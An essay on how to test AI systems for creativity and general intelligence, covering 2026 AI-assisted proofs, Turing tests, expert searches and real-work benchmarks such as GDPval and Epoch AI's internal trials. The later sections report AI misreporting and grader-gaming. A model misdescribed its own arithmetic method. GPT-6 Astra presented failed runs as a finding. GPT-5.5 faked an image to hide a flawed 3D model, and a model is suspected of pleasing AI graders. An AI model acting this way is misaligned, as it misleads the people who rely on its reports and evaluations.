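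The system would start with much of what it needed. By 1911 Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The system would still need the idea that gravity *is* the curvature of space and time, and equations to describe it. In Boden's terms, general relativity both combined existing ideas and transformed physics, which had until then treated space and time as a fixed background.

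Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Libraries misdate books, and a scan of an 1890 textbook may include an introduction from 1950. Evaluators can also leak knowledge. They show the system where to look merely by asking it to reconsider gravity, and if they know the answer, they will find it hard not to encourage the right drafts. A developer could also train hundreds of versions and report only the one that succeeded.

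Another obstacle is the shortage of text. A few groups have trained language models only on old writing, usually to study the past:

- Hayk Grigorian trained TimeCapsuleLLM on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Given the year 1834 as a prompt, it wrote about protests in London, and Grigorian then found that there had been real ones that year.
- Ranke-4B, a family of models from historians and economists in Zurich and Cologne, has versions with different cut-off dates, the earliest in 1913. The researchers trained them on 80 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.
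- Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model called talkie on about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. After seeing examples of programs in Python, a computer language from 1991, it could write some very simple ones, mostly by making small changes to the examples. Some later knowledge had slipped past their filters.

Meta trained Llama 3, a fairly ordinary 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as talkie had and nearly 190 times as much as Ranke-4B. If a 1911 model failed, it might be because it had too little training text, not because systems of its kind can't invent theories.

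The test also relies on a single famous case. Success depends partly on luck, so we could conclude little from one failure. A success would be more impressive, but every developer knows which theory the system has to find and could design the training around it.

A test that forbids all hints and feedback would be stricter than the conditions under which Einstein developed general relativity. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who pointed him to the geometry he needed. In 1915 he exchanged letters with the mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on the same equations.

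A more practical version would use recent discoveries. If a model's training ended in January, an evaluator could block its internet access and ask it for discoveries that scientists published in the following months. The model could be trained on a modern amount of text, and the evaluator would have many discoveries to choose from. But the early ideas behind a discovery often circulate before publication, so some of them could still be in the training data. Using unsolved problems would avoid most of this difficulty.

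### The mathematics of 2026

If a problem is really open, there is no answer that could have leaked. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions in the existing literature, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the owner didn't know of a solution. A famous problem is very unlikely to have an overlooked solution, because hundreds of specialists would have noticed it.

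AI systems helped to solve several famous problems in 2026, and developers released proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Once a person has confirmed that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem, nobody needs to trust the developer that the proof is correct. The check doesn't show how much help the system had.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what people did.

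OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem. They had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, and they set agents to work on all those still open. The Clay Institute had published four formal versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two saying that flows stay smooth and two saying that they can break down. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents.

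After about 100 agents solved an easier problem involving a fluid without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, reports that an OpenAI researcher compared this to a bumble bee cross-pollinating flowers. The group that found the proof had received such insights and took about 88 hours.

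So people supplied the problem, its statement and a good deal of direction, but the hints they passed on came from the agents' own work. The method may have come from elsewhere. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing flows that break down under an outside force. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were extending that work, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even a rumour is a hint, because it suggests that the problem is within reach.

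Scientific American noted that some mathematicians might call the outside force a loophole, because many experts had imagined the problem without one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that a fluid can break down with no outside force.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had wanted to prove it since childhood and had prepared for years. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, he did so in November with Anthropic's Claude, after six weeks' work.

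The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a similar statement in a simpler setting. That argument uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of mathematical transformations, and that Claude calculated how many of them the proof needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was not yet an expert on the parts it had supplied.

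Alpöge had not published his prompts or computing budget when Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* appeared, so outsiders could not tell exactly what he and Claude had each contributed. But he clearly chose the problem and the approach. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can contribute creatively to mathematics at the highest level, but weak evidence that it could have found this proof without a mathematician like Alpöge.

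In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the leading paper distinguishes these spaces from the ordinary sphere with a quantity derived from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof takes a different route. Mikhail Khovanov devised this homology in the 1990s. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu saw new ideas in the proof and said it was partly based on his own work. OpenAI attributes the papers to the model, but this doesn't show how autonomously the model worked, because it leaves open who chose the problem and what prompts they used.

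A less famous result is better evidence of autonomy. In August Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. According to Anthropic, Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

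Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which a program could have sent on a schedule. Claude found the method itself by combining a line of recent papers with one from 2000, which fits Boden's first kind of creativity almost exactly. Anthropic published detailed transcripts, so others can check what Sumner contributed.

| Result in 2026 | Who chose the problem | Earlier work used | Known guidance |
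|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros on the line (August) | Sumner set a harder one | Recent papers and one from 2000 | Mostly encouragement |
| Forced Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI staff | Method similar to that of other mathematicians | Versions of the problem, shifts of effort, pooled insights |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Stepanov's 1969 argument | Choice of approach, steering |
| Smooth Poincaré (December) | Unclear | Khovanov homology, Manolescu's work | Unclear |

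A system can also work autonomously without being creative. According to Anthropic, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, while people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged it. That took great skill, but mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true and why.

### Proofs that nobody understands

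Deutsch asks for explanations, and a proof can be correct without explaining much. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof was about 17 million lines of code. When Alpöge asked Claude to put the proof into words, Claude wrote 250,000 pages that he called "slop". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is only 166 pages long, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it very difficult to get any understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

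These results therefore meet Boden's standard more clearly than Deutsch's. They are new, and settling a famous question is valuable even if nobody yet understands the answer. The Riemann proof was also a surprise, since some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035. It is harder to say whether the proof transformed mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. People will have to digest the proof to learn which it contains.

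That may not take long. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The August result also shows that AI proofs are not always unreadable, because two of Anthropic's mathematicians restated the argument in a short note for experts.

### Do people still do the hard part?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that people do nearly all the intelligent work credited to AI. He lists 17 human contributions to a language model's success, including its training data, its design, the choice of problem and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon course and then walks across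 the finish line.

Roitblat's main distinction is between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a clear goal, a set of possible positions and a set of permitted moves. An ill-structured problem, such as what to do about climate change, has none of these, and much of the difficulty is in finding a useful way to frame it. In his view, people turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, and computers then do the easy part.

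Roitblat also discusses insight problems, in which step-by-step progress is impossible until the solver sees the problem differently. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover the 62 that remain? Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long. The insight is that each domino covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. He wrote that current models could repeat such insights from the web, but couldn't solve insight problems to which nobody knew the answer.

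The 2026 results refute that as a claim about today's systems, unless the systems found their proofs by brute force. OpenAI's agents did write about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, enough to fill about a million books. But there are 30^1,000 (about 10^1,477) possible texts of just 1,000 characters written with 30 symbols. A computer could try every arrangement of dominoes on a chessboard, but no computer could find a long proof by trying every possible text, so the agents must have been good at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

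Roitblat could answer that these problems were still well-structured, because someone else had stated them exactly and Lean could check whether a proof was correct. That is true, but it was equally true for the mathematicians who had failed to solve them. Nobody gave the agents a useful set of moves, just as the rules of grammar don't give a novelist a plot. Hardly anyone would accept that a problem is easy once someone has stated it precisely, since proving the Riemann hypothesis would then be easy.

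His list of human contributions has a similar weakness. People don't design their own brains or write the textbooks they learn from, as Turing's remark about teaching implies. If genes and schooling don't disqualify us, training data and network design can't disqualify a machine. People's contributions after training matter much more, and Roitblat is partly right about those. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis as targets, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude took a small step towards choosing problems when it moved from the Riemann hypothesis to a question it could answer, but that work began with a person's request.

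None of these results shows a system noticing that a question is worth asking, as Riemann did in 1859. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to address a related gap, and Epoch AI found that models doing its own research tasks mostly reused existing ideas. The ability to pose good questions is hard to test because it can take decades to learn whether a question was good. It is also rare among people, so it would be unfair to treat its absence as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

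Roitblat shares Maudlin's concern that a correct answer doesn't show how the system produced it. With an open problem, an evaluator can at least rule out a memorised answer. The main remaining explanation to rule out is human direction, which would be recorded in the prompts. A company that wants credit for its system's autonomy should therefore publish the prompts.

### One field is not enough

A proof of a famous theorem is almost impossible to fake, but it is evidence only of mathematical ability. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a program can mark millions of attempts as right or wrong, which it can't do for philosophy or creative writing. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The same doubt applies to Hassabis's test, because a system that derived general relativity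 might still be unable to run a shop.

Developers also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium Problem in September, and the company announced a solution to one. We therefore can't tell from a list of solved problems how often a system succeeds when someone else chooses the problem. This doesn't weaken the proof itself, since nobody proves a theorem like that by luck.

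General intelligence does not require creativity that produces ideas new to the world, because most people never show it. Such creativity in a single field is also not enough to show general intelligence. The ability to produce ideas that are new to the system itself is plausibly necessary, since a person who could never improvise would struggle with everyday life. An evaluator could test this ability with small, newly invented problems in many fields, such as cooking without eggs or running an office without electricity. Most adults could take the same test, with as little help as the system gets.

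A test based on an open problem, like the single-use tests of learning, needs a new problem for each generation of models. But outsiders can repeat the original test on a model whose training ended before the solution appeared, if they block its internet access and use prompts from someone who hasn't read the solution.

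## Do live judges and real work escape the faults of a fixed test?

Single-use problems protect a test of learning or creativity because nobody can train a system on a question that doesn't exist yet. An examiner who makes up questions during the test can also base each one on the system's last answer. An employer can instead give the system a job and decide whether the result is worth paying for. Neither method needs an answer key that could leak, but both depend on human judges, who can be predictable, biased or expensive.

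### Why is a live examiner harder to prepare for?

A developer can prepare for a benchmark of 400 questions by storing 400 answers. But if an examiner questions Clerk, the imaginary office system, for ten turns and chooses among 20 sensible questions at each turn, the interview can go 20^10 ways, or about ten trillion. The developer can't write a good answer for each.

An examiner can also follow up on a weakness. If Clerk hesitates over an invoice with an odd layout, the examiner can present an odder one, or change one figure and ask what else has to change. On a fixed test, the same weakness might lead Clerk to get one question in 400 wrong.

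This protection lasts only while the questions are hard to predict. Chatbot Arena's users choose their own questions, but some of their requests are repeated word for word. A developer with transcripts of earlier interviews could train a system on the usual topics.

### The Turing test of 2025

In the test Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

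Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then said which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. Some games used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules, to check that the judges were paying attention.

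Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge they were human, plus background facts such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a 19-year-old who liked video games, knew little about the world, used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words. The table shows how often judges took the AI system for the human.

| AI system | Students | Prolific | All games |
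|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. They then tested it on new participants, so picking the best didn't inflate its score.

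GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, but few people took this as proof of AGI, partly because the judges hardly tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing had imagined a judge who might ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. The judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but they seldom tried either.

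The test also rewards a capable system for hiding what it can do. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable clues that a witness was human. A model that answered every chemistry question correctly would give itself away, which is why the persona knew so little. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test directly measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human.

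In every game the judge was also talking to a real person, so GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than that person to win. This is a good answer to the charge that it won by superficial tricks such as slang and missing full stops. But a perfect imitation would win only half its games, because the judge would have nothing to go on. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the judges could tell the two apart but drew the wrong conclusion. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 had matched the judges' idea of a person better than real people did, which is a remarkable but narrow skill.

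### Several days of undisclosed work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes keeping Turing's live judge but dropping the deception. The subject of his "Turing-AGI Test" is either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't disclose it beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls with continuing feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

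Ng shares the worry that developers tune their models to published questions. He also thinks companies have devalued the term AGI by setting a low standard for it, which misleads students choosing a subject and executives deciding where to invest. He would welcome a competition that every system failed, because that result would reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

Unlike shorter tests, his requires the call-centre operator to learn from training, remember it the next day, respond to criticism and deal with angry people. Clerk would fail at the first step, since it can't learn a job from a morning's instruction. Most adults could learn to take calls, so the test seems fair to people as well as to machines.

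But passing a test in a call centre shows only that a system can do that job. Ng lets the judge choose any job and doesn't say how many a system must pass. Suppose a system could do 90% of office jobs as well as a skilled person. If five jobs were chosen at random, it would pass all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5), while a judge who knew its weak points could make it fail every time. The result depends on whether judges choose typical jobs or look for difficult ones, and a fair competition would have to settle that in advance.

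A post in the discussion thread *Turing-AGI Test*, on the forum of Ng's education company, objects that any test a person can design and mark consists of familiar parts. A made-up call-centre program still has menus and buttons like those in a model's training data, so the model might pass by recombining old patterns instead of learning. This is true, but people also bring years of experience with menus to a new job, and testing the system before and after its training period would show whether it had learned anything.

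### Months of searching for a failure

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founders, would use many judges and much more time. Under Legg's proposal, a system first has to match typical people on a large set of cognitive tasks. A team of people then gets a few months to find something that people can typically do and the system can't. They may also examine the system's inner workings. If the team finds nothing, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes. In a 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, Hassabis proposed giving a system to a few hundred leading experts for a month or two to see whether they could find an obvious flaw.

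Legg and Hassabis say who has to search and for how long, which Chollet's criterion leaves open, so their searches can actually end.

A simple calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search would prove. If a system fails a fraction *f* of ordinary tasks, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tasks reveal no failure is

(1 − f)^n

Suppose 200 experts try 50 tasks each and find no failures. If the system failed more than about 0.03% of ordinary tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tasks would be below 5%, so it very probably fails fewer than one in 3,000. Experts who concentrate on likely weaknesses would learn even more, because they would waste fewer attempts.

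A person would also fail the same search. Someone who gets 98% of ordinary tasks right would make about 200 mistakes in 10,000, so a rule that disqualified a system for one mistake would disqualify people too. A sensible rule would disqualify a system only if it failed some kind of task much more often than people do. The experts would have to test some people in the same way to find out how often people fail.

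Individual experts already run small searches of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a notoriously hard university course and do original research. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are so uneven. One person with a handful of ambitious tasks can learn a lot about what a model does well, but finding out what it can't do takes many more people trying ordinary tasks.

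### A panel with money at stake

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel, rather than OpenAI's board alone, would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so, and would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies didn't say in their announcement who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use.

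The panel never had to reach a verdict, because the companies dropped the arrangement in April 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes the clause's definition of AGI, which matches the one in OpenAI's charter. Microsoft still receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from product sales, but now only up to a cap and until 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, however far the technology advances. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

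An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can't make a vague definition precise. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". With so much money at stake, both companies evidently preferred fixed dates.

### Could a table of stored replies pass?

Even an honest and well-informed panel would face the objection that good answers don't prove intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Any conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, and Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible one. At each turn, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and sends its next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but Block said it would have the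 intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. Maudlin's look-up table is a version of this machine.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that such a machine is logically possible, so passing a Turing test can't strictly *prove* intelligence. But it can make the alternative so improbable that the difference has no practical importance. His argument uses the size of the table. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, meaning that each further character about doubles the number of plausible texts. A conversation of 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, can therefore go about

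2^1,500 ≈ 10^451

ways. The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store that many conversations.

The table can be somewhat smaller than this, because it needs only one reply to whatever the judge types. If the judge types half of the 1,500 characters, the table needs about 10^226 entries, which is still far too many to store. Even a short chat would need too large a table. The typical game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages. If the judge wrote four of them at 40 characters each, a complete table would need about 2^160, or 10^48, entries.

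So a machine that can hold a free conversation must produce its replies by some method far more compact than a list of stored answers. Shieber's argument doesn't show that the method must be intelligent. ELIZA is a few pages of rules, many of which turn the user's statement into a question, and it still fooled judges in 23% of games. Its rules would fail a longer and more searching interview, but a judge still has to rule out shallow tricks as well as stored answers.

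### What can internal mechanisms add?

One way to exclude tricks is to examine the mechanisms that produce a system's behaviour. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour. He thinks researchers should stop chasing high scores and work out these mechanisms.

A small experiment shows what examining a network's parameters can reveal. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, so that 112 + 3 makes 2. They trained it on only 30% of the possible sums. The network soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised its examples. After much more training, it suddenly got the others right too. When the researchers examined its parameters, they found that it represented each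 number as a rotation and combined the rotations, which works for any sum. They could also see this method forming well before the scores on new sums improved.

The memorising network and the calculating network scored the same on the sums in the training set. Those scores alone couldn't show which network would handle new sums, but understanding how each one worked could. Testing them on new sums would also have revealed the difference, so here the mechanism mainly explains the result of a held-out test. Understanding the mechanism is more useful when evaluators can't be sure their questions are new, or can't test the situations that matter.

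Examining a system's internal mechanisms can also show whether its account of its own work is true. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which would have misled an examiner who relied on its explanation.

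The second pathway had in effect memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Most adults have memorised that too, so finding a small look-up table inside a system is no reason to call it unintelligent. Nobody knows which mechanisms general intelligence requires, and a system could have it without working like a brain. Researchers can also trace only fragments of what a large model does, and outsiders need access to its parameters to try. For now, evidence about mechanisms can weaken a particular claim, for instance by showing that a model recalled a proof it seemed to discover, but it can't establish AGI by itself.

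### Doing a person's job

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a system passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. He also wanted developers to build one general system that employers could teach, rather than a special program for each job. That condition excludes Clerk, which learns too slowly for an employer to teach.

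Tests of real work usually break jobs into tasks, which loses part of the job. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, describes this as a tension between wanting systems that can do any human job and testing them on narrow tasks. The same task can require very different amounts of initiative. In one of his examples, a system has to process the documents in its inbox according to a manual. In the easiest version, the system is told that rules 7 and 42 may conflict and that it will sometimes have to request more information or refer a case to a manager. In the hardest version, which is the one a human clerk usually has to do, it is told only to follow the manual.

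OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is the best-known test of models on tasks that people are paid to do. It covers 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. An experienced professional completes each task, and other professionals compare that work with a model's without knowing which is which.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

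Two newer tests make the system find the information it needs. AA-Briefcase, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, places each task among thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives systems up to eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one task set during an $880 million purchase of a snack company, with about 2,000 files to search.

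| Test | What counts as success | A leading score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Work a client would accept | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Every criterion met | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| GDPx | Task completed | 12% (best model, early November 2026) |

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. When the Remote Labor Index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of it, and about eight months later Fable 5 reached 16.1%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the same model took a substantial lead on GDPx in November.

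GDPval's much higher score is partly due to its instructions. SemiAnalysis complains that every GDPval prompt contains all the details the model needs, whereas finding them is a large part of most jobs. GDPx's low score is partly due to the work it covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they left out fields such as government and real estate because they want to track AI where it will be most valuable. That makes sense for an investor, but GDPval's attempt to represent the whole economy is closer to what the definition of AGI requires.

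Like the broad sets of ability tests, the Remote Labor Index sets a standard that hardly any single person could meet, because it compares the system with a different specialist on each project. A low score therefore shows that a system can't yet replace the freelance market, but it is weak evidence that the system lacks general intelligence.

### Epoch AI automates itself, or tries to

Epoch AI, the research group behind the board-game test, tried AI systems on its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt per task and no help from people.

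*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers count that as failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

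The second round, in November, included the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

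Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The company Every, whose 30 staff try new models on their own work, also found Astra disappointing. According to Mowshowitz, none of the staff who tried Astra switched back to it, although several mathematicians and programmers elsewhere praised it for very hard problems.

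No model met the standard on any task, but this is less damning than it sounds because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. In October, it removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt and that staff now partly automate. Models will always fail most tasks in a set chosen this way, whatever share of Epoch AI's work they can do. The employees' standard is also strict for a first draft, since the models had one attempt, while people normally get comments from colleagues and try again.

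### Judges, costs and repeatability

Eleven tasks give only a rough estimate of the gap between two models. Suppose the gap typically varies by about 25 points from one task to the next. Its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would probably not be luck, but the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to about 34 points.

Tests of real work also give conflicting results on which of these models is better. Astra beat Fable 5.2 on GDPx, and OpenAI reports that Astra was 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. Epoch AI's staff clearly preferred Fable 5.2's work. All these results could be correct, because GDPx leans towards science and engineering, while Epoch AI's tasks call for more judgement about what readers need. But no single one of them measures ability at work in general.

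Human graders disagree too. On a sample of GDPval tasks, Under30CEO reports, experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert finds it independently with probability *q*, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which makes *q* about 0.82. Errors at that rate pull every score towards 50%. A model whose work was better than the professional's in 90% of tasks would win only about 76% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win about 18%. Averaging several graders per task would reduce this effect, but it would multiply the cost.

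Human grading is already slow. If an evaluator needs two hours to open and inspect each piece of work, grading six models on 240 projects takes 2,880 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. AI graders would be far cheaper, but the Remote Labor Index found them much too generous. The AI graders rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as people did. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and current systems are bad at operating such software. Developers could also train a system to please AI graders, and Mowshowitz suspects that Astra is already good at this.

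Unlike a published benchmark, an organisation's own work always supplies new tasks for testing models. If those tasks stay inside the company, they won't be in any model's training data. But outsiders then can't check the grading, and the staff may prefer work in the house style. The staff may also have an interest in the result, since few people want to learn that a machine can do their job. Hiding which pieces came from people would remove some of this bias. Other organisations can run similar tests on their own work, and Every's experience gives at least some support to Epoch AI's result.

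Market measures, such as the number of jobs companies hand to AI or the profit threshold in Microsoft's 2023 contract, would be hard to fake, but they depend on much besides ability. Companies also have to consider price, legal liability, their customers' trust and the effort of reorganising work. On AA-Briefcase, one task cost about $0.04 with the cheapest model and over $31 with the best. Governments can intervene as well. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index had finished testing it, which changed how many people could use the model without changing its abilities.

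A system can also be widely adopted before it works as well as people do. A company may replace its call-centre staff with a worse system because the system costs a tenth as much, and its customers may put up with it. So how widely a system is used doesn't show whether it can work as well as people do. To test that, an evaluator would have to compare the system's work with people's, without telling the judges what either cost.
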